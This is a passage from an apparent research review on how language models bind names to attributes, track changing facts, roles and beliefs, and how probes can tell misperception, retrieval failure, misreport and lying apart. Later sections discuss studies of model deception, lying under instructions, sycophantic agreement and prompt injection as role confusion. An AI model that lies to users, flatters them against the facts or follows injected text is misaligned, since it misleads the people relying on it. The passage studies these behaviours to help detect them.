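Queries and keys match on order along the main directions of this matrix. To isolate words, the researchers kept the box in the same place but replaced the object paired with it. Order usually took up two or three dimensions of the space that queries and keys share, and words took up nine or ten.

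The researchers then tested whether the heads used these subspaces, using lists of nine objects in nine boxes. They swapped part of the correct box's key with the same part of another box's key. Swapping only the order part, or only the word part, moved some of a head's attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. They measured the heads' attention, not the model's final answer, and tested only heads that already attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

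The method can also divide a head's score for each token into a part due to order, a part due to words and a remainder. In one example, the order part added to the score of one wrong box, the word part added to the score of another, and the two subspaces did not explain the whole score. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores, so someone looking only at the final attention weights could miss these small errors.

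### Facts that change

If a text puts the coffee in box A and later says that someone moved it to box B, the new pairing has to override the original one. A model could keep a record of what is in each box and update it after every sentence. It could also wait for the question and then collect the relevant sentences.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested this with texts that described seven boxes and then up to 12 operations that put an object in a box, removed one or moved one. They trained linear probes on the last token before the answer. If a model keeps a running record, the location of every object should be readable at that token. But in CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of objects mentioned in the text were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in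 the box being asked about were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

Tang and colleagues conclude that once the question shows which box matters, the model gathers the relevant sentences in parallel rather than working through the changes one layer at a time. If it worked layer by layer, probes for the box's earlier contents should succeed in earlier layers than probes for its final contents, but they didn't. Transformers can combine successive changes layer by layer, since other researchers have fine-tuned small models that do. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models had less need to, because each operation named its object.

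Putting an object in a box worked much like stating that it was there. The model used mostly different attention heads to bind the pair but passed on the order information through the same subspace. Removal worked less reliably. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model attaches a "remove tag" to the word "jar", which lowers the jar's rank among the possible answers. Probes could detect the removal at both "jar" and "2". When the researchers erased this information at "jar" in an early layer, the model went back to listing the jar, but erasing it at "2" had no effect. The model therefore didn't use the information at "2", which would have limited the removal to the right box.

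The tag the model does use applies to the jar in every box. This caused no errors in the original test, where each object appeared only once, but Tang and colleagues predicted it would in other texts. They wrote 300 texts for each of three situations and measured how often the model wrongly left an object out of its answer.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. The text says to remove it from Box 0, then asks about Box 3. | 84% | 49% |
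| Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill. The text removes the one in Box 0, then asks about Box 3. | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and puts it in Box 0, then asks about Box 0. | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the remove tag in a single layer brought back the missing hat or pill in 59% to 74% of these failures. It brought back the peach in only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's failures, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two operations right.

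A move combines both kinds of operation, so in the coffee example the model would mark "coffee" as removed and box B as containing it. It isn't clear how the mark on box B overcomes a removal that applies everywhere, because the team could not trace the rest of the removal mechanism. Most of the detailed results come from CodeLlama-13B, which listed a box's full contents correctly less than 30% of the time after one or more changes, so the researchers worked mainly with cases in which the first word of its answer was right.

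### The rebinding circuit

In Oh and Demberg's swap experiments, the model seemed to redirect its lookup instead of rewriting the stored pairs, which they describe as a change in the tag it looks for. When asked about either of the two swapped boxes, the model looks for the other box's tag. It still uses a box's own tag for any box that wasn't swapped. For example, if Box R and the rabbit have tag 0 and Box S and the sock have tag 1, a question about Box R after the swap leads the model to look for tag 1 and find the sock.

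To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from texts in which the boxes held different objects. They kept the heads whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right answer and sorted them into five groups by apparent role. In the proposed circuit, the first group holds the original pairing of boxes and objects, and the second carries information about the boxes through the swap instruction. The third determines which box's original contents are needed after the swap. The fourth, called "dereferencers", carries the resulting tag to the end of the question. The fifth attends to the object with that tag and raises the object's score.

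In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. None of the 38 came from the group that holds the original pairing. The pairing may already have been in the residual stream, which this test left intact.

Oh and Demberg then copied only the dereferencers' attention weights from a text that listed the boxes in a different order. The correct answer in the original text was "sock", but the copied weights pointed to the position of "rabbit" in that text, and the score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79. When they instead copied weights from a text with the same box order but "egg" in place of "sock", the score for "egg" rose by only 0.26. The weights evidently determine which position the model reads from, without carrying the object.

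They also changed the tags in the dereferencers' queries and keys. Changing the query's tag made a different pair receive the most attention in 47% of cases, and changing the keys' tags did so in 31%. If the heads work by matching the query's tag to the keys' tags, making both changes should restore the original match. It mostly did: a different pair received the most attention in only 12% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. The effects were much weaker in Gemma-3-12B. In two Llama models, changing the query had little effect, and changing both did not restore the match. So the evidence for this kind of matching is strong in only one of the four models.

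### Where the two accounts conflict

Oh and Demberg regard their results as agreeing with those of Tang and colleagues, and both studies reject the idea that the model keeps a running record. But they disagree about whether a change marks the object. Tang and colleagues say that it does, and that the model later combines such marks in parallel. In Oh and Demberg's account, the object keeps its original tag, and the model has to apply the swap before it can look for the object.

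The wording of the tests may explain the difference. "Remove the jar from Box 2" names the object, so the model can attach a mark to it. "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" names only the boxes, so the model has no object to mark. If so, models may use either method depending on the sentence, and neither account would cover every case.

A chain of swaps would be a harder test for both. Suppose boxes R, S and T contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy, and the text swaps the contents of R and S, then those of S and T. Box T now contains the rabbit. To find it by redirection, the model has to work backwards from T to S and then from S to R. If it applied the swaps in the wrong order, it would answer "sock". A model that collects the swaps in parallel has no obvious way to choose the right order. Oh and Demberg tried texts with an extra distractor swap but leave multiple swaps to later work. Tang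 and colleagues tested chains of puts, removals and moves. Given two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B was right 91% of the time when one operation affected the box in question and 57% when seven did.

### Errors to expect

A blurred position should make a model confuse neighbours. If Greg were in the middle of a long list, a model that relied on position would tend to give him the job of someone listed near him, and would seldom choose a job from the other end of the list or one missing from the text. In some models, recall suffers even on short lists. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs it took for recall to fall halfway from its single-pair level to chance. In 29 open models of up to 12 billion parameters, the number ranged from 3 to 24, the most they could measure.

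A model that relies on the lexical mechanism should instead confuse entities with similar names. Enouen and Galhotra tested their small models on texts with four keys, each made of four hyphenated words, and asked for the value paired with one of them. When the keys shared no words, the older design was right 97% of the time and the newer, more lexical one 88%. When the keys shared two words, accuracy fell to 85% for the older design and 57% for the newer one. However, the newer design was much better at tasks that required several values at once, where similar keys did not compete.

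The reflexive mechanism could fail when the queried word appears more than once. If John put a toy in the kitchen and Mary put a toy in the office, each "toy" would hold a pointer to a different person, and a question about the toy in the office might pick up the pointer to John. This is only an inference from how the mechanism works, because every item in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists was different.

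If models leave old facts in place when something changes, they should also give outdated answers. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models, including closed ones such as GPT-5. Each model read a stream of changing values for 46 categories and had to give the latest value in each. Average accuracy fell from 94% to 3% as the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, although Claude Opus 4.5 stayed far more accurate than most. In 56% of the errors, the model gave an earlier value from the right category. Values from another category made up 0.7% of errors and invented values 0.2%. In most of the remaining errors, the model gave no value.

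*Unable to Forget*, a 2025 paper on the same kind of task, adds that wrong answers are at first mostly the values just before the current one. As updates accumulate, the wrong answers come from much further back. This pattern resembles the effect of a blurred position, here among successive versions of one fact, but the tests recorded only answers, so they can't show which mechanism produced them. An outdated answer also differs from misbinding, because the attribute did once belong to the entity.

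## Binding to roles, speakers and believers

"Greg is a nurse" allows only one sensible pairing of name and job, but "Alice thanks Bob" contains two names, and either person could be the one giving thanks. To distinguish this sentence from "Bob thanks Alice", a model has to represent who fills which role, which is called role-filler binding. The roles are places in a structure, such as thanker and thanked, and the fillers are whatever occupies them.

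### Tensor products

Adding a tag to each name would not be enough if a single vector had to represent the whole sentence. Addition ignores grouping, so both sentences would get the same total:

$$(\text{Alice} + \text{thanker}) + (\text{Bob} + \text{thanked}) = (\text{Bob} + \text{thanker}) + (\text{Alice} + \text{thanked})$$

Binding tags avoid this problem when each name and each job has its own token, and therefore its own vector.

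In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying fillers by roles instead. He is also a co-author of the paper by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, which looks for this scheme in language models. Each filler *f* and each role *r* has a vector. Their tensor product, *f* ⊗ *r*, is a table of every number in *f* multiplied by every number in *r*, and the sum of these tables represents the sentence:

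$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

For example, let Alice be (1, 2), Bob (3, 0), thanker (1, 1) and thanked (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, "Alice thanks Bob" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and "Bob thanks Alice" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

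The first column is the sum of the two names, which is the same in both sentences. The second column is the difference between the names, and its sign depends on who thanked whom.

To recover the thanker, we multiply the table by the vector (½, ½), whose product with the thanker vector is 1 and with the thanked vector is 0. The first table gives (1, 2), the vector for Alice, and the second gives (3, 0), the vector for Bob. This step, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. Zhang and McCoy point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) that a linear probe performs the same kind of calculation. If a model's activations have this structure, a probe should be able to read out who fills each role.

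### Who did what to whom

Language models have no component that computes tensor products, but training might produce equivalent activations. To find out, McCoy and colleagues recorded the activations at the full stop after sentences such as "The captain helped the baker" in seven open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They fitted a tensor product equation to these activations and trained a separate network to reconstruct each sentence from the real activations. When they gave this network the equation's output instead, it still reconstructed every simple sentence perfectly, including who helped whom.

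The equation also worked for combinations of word and role missing from the data used to fit it, such as "scientist" as the subject when the word had only appeared in other roles. It could not have done so if the models stored an unrelated vector for every combination.

The separate network shows only that the information is available. To test whether a model uses it, the team ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with the equation's output in place of the model's own activations for the input at every layer. Across six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original.

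They then changed individual roles. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. They asked the model to put the sentence in the present tense, and in 98% of such cases it responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90%. Role changes worked much less well when the team edited only the activations at the moved word. The model apparently spreads information about structure over several tokens, so a probe at one token could miss part of what the model uses.

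It is less clear whether these roles concern meaning. In the simple sentences, the subject is always the second word, so a role could just be a position. When the sentences varied in structure, an equation with positional roles fitted the activations at the full stop better than one with grammatical roles. In GPT-OSS-20B, though, edits worked well when they followed the grammar but not when they followed only word order. Even a grammatical role can differ from a role in the event. Bob is the subject of "Bob is thanked by Alice", but Alice does the thanking.

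*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared active and passive sentences to separate the effect of a sentence's structure from that of its meaning. It tested four older models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained only to predict words. In all four, the activations for "The lawyer saved the author" were more similar to those for "The author saved the lawyer" than to those for "The author was saved by the lawyer". People who rated pairs of this kind instead judged the sentences with the same meaning to be more alike.

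Roles could still be present in a small part of the activations. The researchers therefore trained classifiers to tell whether two sentences had the same person acting and the same person acted upon, across 12 sentence structures. Most were less than 60% accurate, and guessing would be 50% accurate. A classifier that used the attention weights of a single head in BERT, one of the four models, reached 79%. Role information was easier to find in that head's attention weights than in the activations. The researchers could run this test only on BERT, because in the other models, words cannot attend to later words.

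Dawlah and colleagues, who also varied the voice and word order of their sentences, found that a model can depend on role information that probes barely detect. Their probes for roles scored close to chance on the part of the residual stream that translates readily into words. They then erased the ten most active directions of this part at the token for the person in question. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy at identifying who performed the action fell from 99% to 74%, although the model still matched people to descriptions of their professions 92% of the time. Erasing random directions had almost no such effect. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to roles, so the result may depend on a model's size or its training to follow instructions.

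### A grid of people and relations

A person can also have several attributes of the same kind. If Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, both cities belong to Sean, and a model needs the relation to tell them apart. The grid that Dai and colleagues found in their 2026 study has one cell for each combination of a person's number and a relation's number. If the text also says that Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin, Berlin is in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

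To find where a model represents these numbers, they used partial least squares, which finds the directions in which activations vary most closely with a set of labels. At layer 15 of Llama3-8B, a handful of directions predicted both numbers almost perfectly, and the two main ones form the grid.

The researchers then asked questions of the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The relation isn't named, so the model has to work it out from Perm and apply it to Jose. They moved the activation at "Berlin" in the original text around the grid in small steps. The model's score for "Berlin" as the answer was highest when the activation was in its own cell and fell smoothly as the activation moved away.

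They also moved activations in the question. If the example is Sean and Phoenix, the right answer for Jose is Austin, his birthplace. Moving "Phoenix" one cell along the relation direction should make the model favour Berlin. These edits lowered the score for the original answer and raised it for the answer expected after the edit. Moving the name in the question along the person direction had the corresponding effect. Disturbing the attributes in the text along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions hardly changed it. The grid evidently influences the answer, but the changes in score do not show how often an edit would change the model's answer.

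Directions fitted to texts on one subject were often poor at predicting the numbers in texts on another. Shifting the activations by the average difference between the two kinds of text improved the predictions. In real documents, the pattern was identifiable when passages resembled the artificial texts used for fitting. Anyone using the grid to read a model's bindings would probably have to recalibrate it for each subject.

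### Who believes what

A text can also describe what different people believe, and a model then has to bind each belief to the right person. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied this with short stories about two characters. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what one of them believes a container holds, and the correct answer is "unknown" if that character couldn't have seen what went into it. The main results come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Further tests used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is much larger than most models in binding research.

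They found a repeated pattern that they call a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to some useful information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. An attention head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address. When the query and key match, the head copies the payload to the later token.

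To answer what Carla believes the cup contains, the model uses two lookbacks. Each character, container and drink has an order tag, which records whether it came first or second. At the token "coffee", the model stores copies of the tags for Carla and the cup as an address, with coffee's own order tag as the payload. The question supplies pointers for Carla and the cup, and the first lookback retrieves the tag "second drink". This tag then acts as the pointer for another lookback, which retrieves the word "coffee". In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the steps take place in roughly these layers:

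| Layers | Information | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Order tags of the characters and containers | Their own names |
| 33–38 | Copies of those tags, with the drink's order tag | The drink |
| 34–52 | Order tag of the right drink | Last token |
| From 56 | The drink itself | Last token |

A patching experiment distinguished the tag from the word. The researchers took a story whose answer was "coffee", the second drink, and replaced the last token's activations with those from another story whose answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. Patching after layer 56 made the model answer "tea". Patching between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either question. In those layers, the activations must have held a reference to the first drink rather than the word "tea".

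To test the stored bindings, they took a second story with the same two sentences in the opposite order. They replaced the activations at each drink with those for the same drink in the reordered story. This kept the words the same but swapped their order tags. When they did this in layers 33 to 38, the model gave the other drink.

In these stories, the character who knows what is in a container is always the one who filled it. The model could therefore answer by binding each drink to the person who poured it, without representing beliefs separately. Other stories remove this overlap with a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions," so that Bob knows about the coffee although Carla poured it.

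Prakash and colleagues found another lookback for these stories. The model generates a reference at the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy there as an address and sends another to later tokens as a pointer. When they replaced that sentence's activations with those from a story where the character could see, the answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Replacing the activations of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, they had to replace both together, as one would expect if the pointer and address have to match.

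This lookback seems to retrieve the order tag of the character being watched, which gives the model access to what that character knows. If so, the model connects Bob to Carla and Carla to the coffee, and doesn't need to attach a separate copy of "coffee" to Bob. However, with only two characters in each story, the researchers couldn't establish exactly what the lookback retrieves. They also analysed only cases that the model answered correctly, so the experiments don't show which step fails when a model credits a character with someone else's knowledge.

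### Who is speaking

In a conversation, a model also has to keep track of who said what. Chat systems label each part of their input with its source, such as the user or the model itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) trained role probes to identify which speaker a model internally assigns to a piece of text, and found that the assigned speaker can differ from the labelled one.

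The model may also be speaking as somebody else. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma-3-4B-IT answering as an ordinary assistant, playing a part such as a janitor or a dog, and writing stories about characters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features. In a middle layer, the assistant's answers shared 44 of the selected features with the played parts but only seven with the stories. The researchers confirmed their key findings on Llama-3.1-8B. The model apparently represents a part it plays much as it represents the assistant, which could make it difficult to tell from the activations whether a false statement belongs to the part or to the assistant. The study did not test this, since it examined styles of speaking and not who a claim belongs to.

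Attribution matters for honesty because a model may assert someone else's claim as its own. Suppose a user writes, "My brother says Laura is a nurse, but her contract says she is a physicist." If the model later states that Laura is a nurse, it may have correctly bound Laura to "nurse" within the brother's claim but failed to bind the claim to the brother. The statement would then be false and confident, but not a lie. Someone who read only the pairing of Laura and "nurse" from the activations might conclude that the model believed Laura was a nurse, when it could have been representing what the brother said.

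## Misperception, retrieval failure and misreport

Suppose a model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and is then asked "Is Laura a nurse?" To answer correctly, it has to bind each person to a job while reading, look up Laura's job, compare it with "nurse" and turn the result into a word. A fault at any of these steps could produce the same false "yes", but the activations should differ depending on which step failed.

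If the model never bound Laura to "physicist", or bound her to "nurse", the error is a misperception. If it formed the right binding but retrieved a wrong one when answering, the error is a retrieval failure. A misreport is an answer that contradicts a binding the model formed and successfully retrieved. A lie is a misreport intended to make the hearer believe something false.

| Error | Tags in the passage | Last token before the answer | What should turn "yes" into "no" |
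|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Laura's tag matches "nurse", or neither job clearly | "Nurse", or no clear job | Correcting the tags in the passage |
| Retrieval failure | Laura's tag matches "physicist" | Greg's tag, then "nurse" | Putting Laura's tag at the last token |
| Misreport | Laura's tag matches "physicist" | Laura's tag, then "physicist" | Changing a step after retrieval |
| Lie | Laura's tag matches "physicist" | Laura's tag, then "physicist" | Removing the reason to mislead |

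These are predictions based on mechanisms researchers have traced, mostly in open models reading short artificial texts. The prediction for retrieval failure has the most direct support, because experimenters can cause that failure deliberately. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* did this in a steering experiment that changed the tag at the entity in the question and left the stored pairs unchanged.

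A misreport can be an innocent mistake. A yes/no question requires a comparison, and a model that had retrieved "physicist" could still get the comparison wrong or answer "yes" because of a general tendency to do so. Asking "What is Laura's job?" would help to identify this kind of mistake, since a model that had made it should answer the open question correctly.

A lie may look like any other misreport when the model answers, but if the model says "yes" so that the hearer will believe it, the answer should change when misleading the hearer would achieve nothing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play. The dog may simply have learned that whining opens the door, and one way to find out is to watch what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. They think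 a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably also giving a learned response, without trying to make Alice believe anything. If so, its answers could be misreports, but they would not be lies.

### Why "misperceives or misreports" is incomplete

A retrieval failure is different from both a misperception and a misreport. The model bound Laura to "physicist", so it perceived the passage correctly, but it failed to retrieve that binding when it answered. In a misreport, it would have retrieved the binding and then contradicted it. Anyone who compared only the stored binding with the answer would mistake this error for a misreport.

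Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied errors in which the model gives a wrong answer although a probe can still read the right one. Their models saw eight entities, each paired with an obligation, then a block of random tokens, then a question about one entity. The pairs changed at random on every trial, so the models could not rely on associations learned in training. Nothing in the task gave the models a reason to mislead anyone. On trials the models got wrong, probes found the correct obligation more often than chance. When the researchers kept the list the same and changed only the entity in the question, the probe's reading generally changed to match, so the probe was reading the obligation bound to that entity and not just picking out a recent one.

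The probe in these experiments read the last token, where the model produces its answer. The right obligation had evidently reached that token in some form, which makes it less clear what "successfully retrieved" means. One way to settle this is to treat retrieval as a competition. If both "physicist" and "nurse" reach the last token and "nurse" has more influence on the answer, the error is a retrieval failure, even if a probe can read "physicist" there. In a misreport, "physicist" has to win the competition before a later step overturns the result. A probe alone can't distinguish these cases.

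### What makes a false answer a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) notes that philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying. Under the traditional definition, a person lies by telling someone else something they believe is false, intending the other person to believe it. The statement can still be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. Similarly, a model that had wrongly bound Laura to "nurse" and said "no" to mislead the user would be lying, although its answer was correct. Checking answers against the passage would miss both the lie and the misperception behind it.

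Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Some think a frightened witness who gives false testimony is lying even if they don't want anyone to believe it. If so, researchers could call some misreports lies without working out whether the model intended to deceive, but they would still have to know what the model believed. Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that every reasonable definition of lying requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false or doesn't believe to be true.

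These two conditions give different results for a model that formed no binding for Laura but confidently said "yes" anyway. It would have no belief about whether Laura was a nurse, so its answer would be insincere only under the broader condition. Defining a lie as a kind of misreport excludes this case, because the model retrieved nothing for its answer to contradict.

All of this assumes that a model can have beliefs and intentions and make assertions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes this assumption as highly controversial. One could instead define lying by its effects on users, but Williams and colleagues point out that the hope of detecting lies from a model's internal states depends on a definition in which those states matter.

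### What would count as a belief about the input

A model's activations can contain information that the model does not believe. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes between a model knowing something and researchers learning it by examining the model. The researchers might learn it even if the state they examined was not a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They had in mind a general representation of whether statements are true, but the criteria also work for bindings:

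- Accuracy: on passages simple enough for the model to understand, the bindings that researchers read from the activations should mostly be right.
- Coherence: "Laura is a physicist" and "The physicist is Laura" should give the same reading.
- Uniformity: the same method should work for jobs, countries and the contents of boxes.
- Use: the model should rely on the binding to produce its answers.

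No single criterion is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that other researchers trained only for accuracy. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60% once the statements included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

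There is good evidence that models use binding tags, since swapping the tags swaps the answers. The evidence that the tags work the same way across tasks and subjects is mixed. Tags from some tasks worked in others, but the directions that Dai and colleagues fitted to people and relations often failed on a new subject. Use is also a matter of degree. Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model can rely on a piece of information for one question and ignore it for another.

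Another approach is to infer beliefs from behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different judgements or decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They assumed that one number *z*, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly the model believes something about a case. For a yes/no decision *j*, the probability of "yes" follows

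$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z)$$

The values of α and β can differ between decisions, but the same *z* has to explain all of a model's responses to a case. For highly capable models, a *z* inferred from some responses predicted the others, ranking about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

Researchers could test for a belief about Laura in a similar way, by asking who the physicist is, whether Laura and Greg have the same job, and which of them should give an injection. A model that believed Laura was a nurse should get all of these consistently wrong. But a model keeping up a lie might do the same, and Smith and colleagues warn that questioning a model may be unreliable in this situation. The best evidence for a belief about the input would therefore be a binding that researchers can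 read across different wordings and subjects, and that changes a wide range of answers when they edit it.

### Sorting disagreements by confidence

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, made an early attempt to classify disagreements between probes and outputs. In their opening example, a model gives a high probability to "yes" when asked "Is Sting a police officer?", while a linear probe on its activations favours "no". Other researchers had compared such mismatches to deception. Liu and colleagues instead asked how confident the probe and the output each were, and defined three classes:

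| Class | Output | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Confident and wrong | Uncertain |
| "Deception" | Confident and wrong | Confident and right |
| Heterogeneity | More accurate on some questions | More accurate on others |

"Cognitive Dissonance" tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on general yes/no questions, science exam questions, and true and false claims from a dataset called CREAK. Most disagreements between the probe and the model's output occurred where either was uncertain. Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe was often wrong on that dataset. GPT-J's own answers on CREAK were 50.4% accurate, about the same as guessing, and the researchers thought better prompts might change the pattern substantially.

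The probes also missed things that the outputs got right, so a probe is an incomplete record of what the model knows. On the science questions, GPT-J's output was 84.1% accurate and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities was 90.5% accurate.

Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because a confident disagreement is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. They classify disagreements by confidence, not by where the error arose, so "deception" could include both retrieval failures and misreports. Their questions tested facts learned in training, so the proportions may not apply to bindings from a passage. Confidence still matters for those bindings, because a probe that only slightly favours "physicist" is weak evidence that the model had the right one.

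### Hard cases

Suppose Laura's and Greg's tags are so similar that the model only slightly favours "nurse" for Laura. This is a misperception if the tags were already similar in the passage, and a retrieval failure if they were distinct there but blurred on the way to the last token. If the model holds both bindings weakly at both stages, there may be no good reason to prefer either label. A confident "yes" would overstate the model's evidence, but it would not be a misreport, because the model had not clearly retrieved the right job.

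A model asked about Laura might also misread the question as "Is Greg a nurse?" Its bindings, lookup and answer would then all be correct for that question. This can be called a retrieval failure because the model used Greg's binding to answer a question about Laura, but the fault would be in the activations at the question, before any lookup. The labelling scheme in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) treats a misread option as an ordinary error unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead.

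An instruction to answer the opposite should produce misreports if the model retrieves the right job and then reverses its answer, but it is hard to show that this happens. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 97% to 10%. They infer that the facts survived in the activations and that later layers switched the answer, but they acknowledge that their probes can't prove this. The probes predicted the answer the model had been told to give, so they would also succeed if the switch happened earlier. A separate analysis found the largest changes in early to middle layers.

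Even a proven reversal would not be a lie if the user had asked for it, because the user would know to expect a false answer. If a developer had asked for it instead, an unsuspecting user could be misled, but perhaps only the developer would have intended that.

Role-play raises a similar problem. An actor who says something false on stage is not normally lying, because the audience isn't meant to believe it. Smith and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, playing a secret service agent who guards classified documents and assures the president that they are safe. The model added stage directions about its posture and voice, which suggests it treated the exchange as fiction. In such scenarios, Google's models almost always dropped the role when told to stop role-playing. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard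 to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think this prompt changed what the model believed about itself.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found changes of this sort in the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They identified a direction that separated true from false answers, even when the model had been told to answer everything with the opposite. They then replayed a conversation about the model's own consciousness. The separation reversed for questions on that topic but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. A story clearly framed as science fiction had a much weaker effect. So if a model playing a part says that Laura is a nurse, we can't assume that it still represents her as a physicist.

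A bias can also act at any stage. A stereotype about women and nursing could make a model bind Laura to "nurse" as it reads, which would be a misperception. It could also change the answer after the model had retrieved "physicist", which would be an unintended misreport. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that activations and outputs sometimes agree and sometimes conflict in models that read images. The internal association and the output were both male for firefighters, but for babysitters the internal association was sometimes female while the output was male. Neither answer was an error about the input, because the images didn't show the person's gender clearly. Still, the outputs alone could not have shown where the bias acted.

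A model that agrees with a user's false claim may be misreporting to please the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this explanation on two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5, and Claude Sonnet 5. The user's claim changed the models' answers by a similar amount whether the user or only a private grader would see them, which suggests that the models were treating the claim as evidence. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) likewise found that when the prompt included a user's opinion, the model did not strongly prefer the correct answer at any layer.

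Those experiments tested knowledge from training. When the information comes from a passage, the order of the text matters, because a token cannot attend to later ones. If a user says "I'm sure Laura is a nurse" before the passage, the claim could change how the model binds Laura as it reads. If the user says it afterwards, the tags in the passage can't change, but the claim can create a rival binding between Laura and "nurse" at its own tokens. Retrieving this rival binding would be a retrieval failure, even if the answer looked like flattery.

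## Wrong answers while the right binding is still readable

If a model calls Laura a nurse because retrieval failed, a probe should still be able to find "physicist" in its activations. Three studies from 2026 report gaps of this kind between available information, which can be decoded from the activations, and used information, which affects the answer.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, define both in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *V* be the right answer, *H* the activations at the last token and *Y* the answer the model chooses:

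$$I_{\mathrm{avail}} = I(V;H), \qquad I_{\mathrm{used}} = I(V;Y)$$

The model computes its answer *Y* from *H*, so *Y* can't contain more information about the right answer than *H* does. With 50 equally likely answers, identifying the right one takes about 5.6 bits. A model that is right 25.5% of the time uses at least 0.6 bits. If a probe can extract more information about the right answer from *H* than *Y* contains, the model has left some of it unused.

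This definition treats the activations as a whole. If they contain two copies of a fact, the definition can't show which copy the model relied on. To find out, a researcher has to change each copy separately.

### A second copy that many questions ignore

Bogdan and Lindsey found such copies with their multi-slot probe. It contains four linear classifiers, which they call slots, and a separate router for each character in the text. The router determines how much weight each slot gets at a given token. If $h_t$ is the residual stream at token *t*, the probe's prediction for the trait of character *e* is

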